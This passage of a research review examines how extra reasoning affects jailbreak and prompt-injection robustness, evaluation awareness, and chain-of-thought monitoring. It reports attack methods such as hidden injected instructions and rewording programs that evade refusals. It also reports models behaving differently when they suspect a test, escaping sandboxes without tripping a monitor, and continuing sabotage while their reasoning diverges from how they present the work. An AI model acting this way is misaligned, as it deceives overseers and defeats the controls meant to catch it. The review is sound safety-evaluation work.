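Choosing the answer the model was most certain of made attacks much more successful, because this tended to select unsafe answers. Other researchers have used a model's certainty to pick out correct answers in mathematics.

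The evidence that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model is weaker than the evidence of inconsistency. The training taught the models a new way of reasoning that ended in refusal for harmful prompts, so an answer that helps with such a prompt may resemble the original model's answers whatever caused it. The losses on the general tests fit this explanation, because moving away from the original model hurt performance there too. The same safety classifier filtered the training examples, supplied the reward and judged the attacks, so the results don't reveal its mistakes. The selection step also added almost nothing against the program that revises its requests.

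Researchers have also studied how best to teach models the rules. In tests on open models, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* found that referring to detailed safety codes made models less helpful and didn't reliably make them less harmful, while simple rules with worked cases did better. Developers can also have a model reason about rules in stages during use. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), the model considers a set of rules about behaviour and another about safety, then revises its answer as a whole. Each step alone brought only small gains, and the full sequence worked best.

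### Extra reasoning against attacks

Attackers try to talk a model out of applying its rules. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes this harder. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train the models against the attacks they studied.

Many of the researchers' tasks were artificial, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled the space between the markers with examples in which the answer was always 42. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read. Sometimes a little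 reasoning made an attack more successful at first, probably because the model needed to reason to follow a more complicated instruction, such as multiplying the right answer by seven.

In a more realistic test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four.

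| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |

Finding an attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. If every attempt had the same chance, a person who made ten attempts would succeed 61 percent of the time at the lowest level and 36 percent at the highest. A person who made 100 would almost always succeed at either level.

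Extra reasoning didn't help when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. A program that reworded harmful questions got answers within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing signs of bad intent. One model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but described how people had done it in the past. The automated grader counted this as a failure, while Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in the answer. They compare the model to a judge applying the law, who benefits from more time when the law is clear but still needs someone to decide what a vague law forbids.

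Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead. But at every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues suspect the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult cases could cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

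Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason longer. But when the reasoning was exposed, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning has more chances to include something it shouldn't. If every 100 tokens had a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret, a 1,000-token chain would reveal it about 10 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token chain 63 percent of the time.

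*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain this. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If that is right, extra reasoning can't replace safety training, because it works mainly by applying what training already put into the policy.

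### Comparing a deployed model with itself

The best evidence would come from testing a single deployed model on the same prompts at each level of reasoning and reporting harmful answers and needless refusals separately. The o1 card compares different models. Zaremba and colleagues varied the reasoning of a single model, but they measured how well attacks worked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* comes closer because it compares refusals with and without reasoning in models such as Claude Opus 4.6. These results rest on different prompts, graders and definitions of effort, so putting them in one table would be misleading.

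Developers also choose which tests to run and publish. OpenAI itself wrote the harder refusal test in the o1 card. It also warns that updates and system prompts may slightly change the results for the version in use.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, describes this as an important limitation of its work, because these models may then change their behaviour.

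A model can recognise a test without acting differently, so it helps to measure the influence directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such measure, from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge scored readings of the model's internal state and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers can't correct for it.

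A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort any comparison between levels of reasoning, because a model that reasons longer has more opportunity to notice a test. Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of harmful requests when it thinks they are real and 2 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20 percent of the time at low effort and 90 percent at high effort, its measured compliance falls from 8.4 to 2.8 percent. The model would seem three times safer at high effort, but only because it spotted more of the tests.

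OpenAI has reported the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where there is no artificial test to detect. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for signs of deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal state. With that access, testers can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention, and alter the state to see whether the behaviour changes.

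### Testing the system that people will use

A safety result applies to the amount and kind of computation used in the test. A company has tested a different system from the one it deploys if it tests single answers but deploys best-of-16, which generates 16 answers and selects one. The same is true if it tests at high effort but lets customers choose low effort. Testing each setting takes a lot of computation. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. For a best-of-16 system, that means generating about 48,000 answers.

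The settings that matter may also change after release, because one that is too expensive to test widely at first could become ordinary. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Ryan Kidd expected developers to keep spending more on inference. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task in one reasoning test, but Kidd noted that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same task would cost $30 two years later.

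Companies may also reserve their largest amounts of computation for internal use. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that policymakers may know less about the most capable models if companies spend inference compute on training, for example by alternating search with distillation. A company may already have relied on a stronger combination of model and search by the time outsiders test the public model.

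Models also need testing at low reasoning settings. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning when the stakes are high, but this protects a system only if an attacker can't cut the reasoning short. They note that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

### Policies and monitors as evaluators

In deliberative alignment, the written policy and the reward model that grades answers against it determine what counts as a good answer. A mistake in either can be trained into the model, and more reasoning may then make the model apply the mistaken rule more consistently. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* concluded that people should think harder about what these written policies contain. Any evaluator that chooses among a model's outputs needs the same care, since over-optimising for its scores can undo good behaviour the model has learned.

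A monitor that blocks an agent's actions is also an evaluator. If the agent responds to each block by trying something else, it is in effect searching for actions that the monitor misses. AISI tested how often models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

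AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45 percent excludes runs in which the model refused. It refused in 64 percent of runs, which lowered the rate of unnoticed escape across all runs to about 16 percent. If the model never refused and an alarm led only to another independent attempt, it would have an 83 percent chance of escaping unnoticed within three attempts. An alarm should therefore end the run or bring in a person.

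### Whether the reasoning stays readable

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can provide evidence that the finished work lacks. In one set of tests, AISI gave models a history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its presentation of the work in 65 percent of cases, and a monitor that saw only the finished work could easily miss these. The figure was 5 to 8 percent for two older Claude models. AISI doesn't know the cause.

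This evidence may be getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* had called the chain of thought "load-bearing", because models of that time couldn't think as well without it. That is still true of the hardest problems, but a model can now do much more before it has to write anything down. Switching thinking off therefore removes less reasoning than it used to, which makes comparisons with thinking on and off harder to interpret.

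AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit the content, the test doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary use.

A model's reasoning can be kept readable without being shown to everyone. Wu and colleagues' results suggest hiding it from potential attackers, but monitors and outside testers still need to see it, and they don't always get to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models for sabotage of safety research. The testers could see the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5.

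A readable chain of thought that cites the right rule is limited evidence that the rule determined the answer. Deliberative alignment trains models to write such chains, so a model could learn to cite rules for answers it reached for other reasons. Testers could check by changing the rule partway through a chain, letting the model continue, and seeing whether its answer changes.
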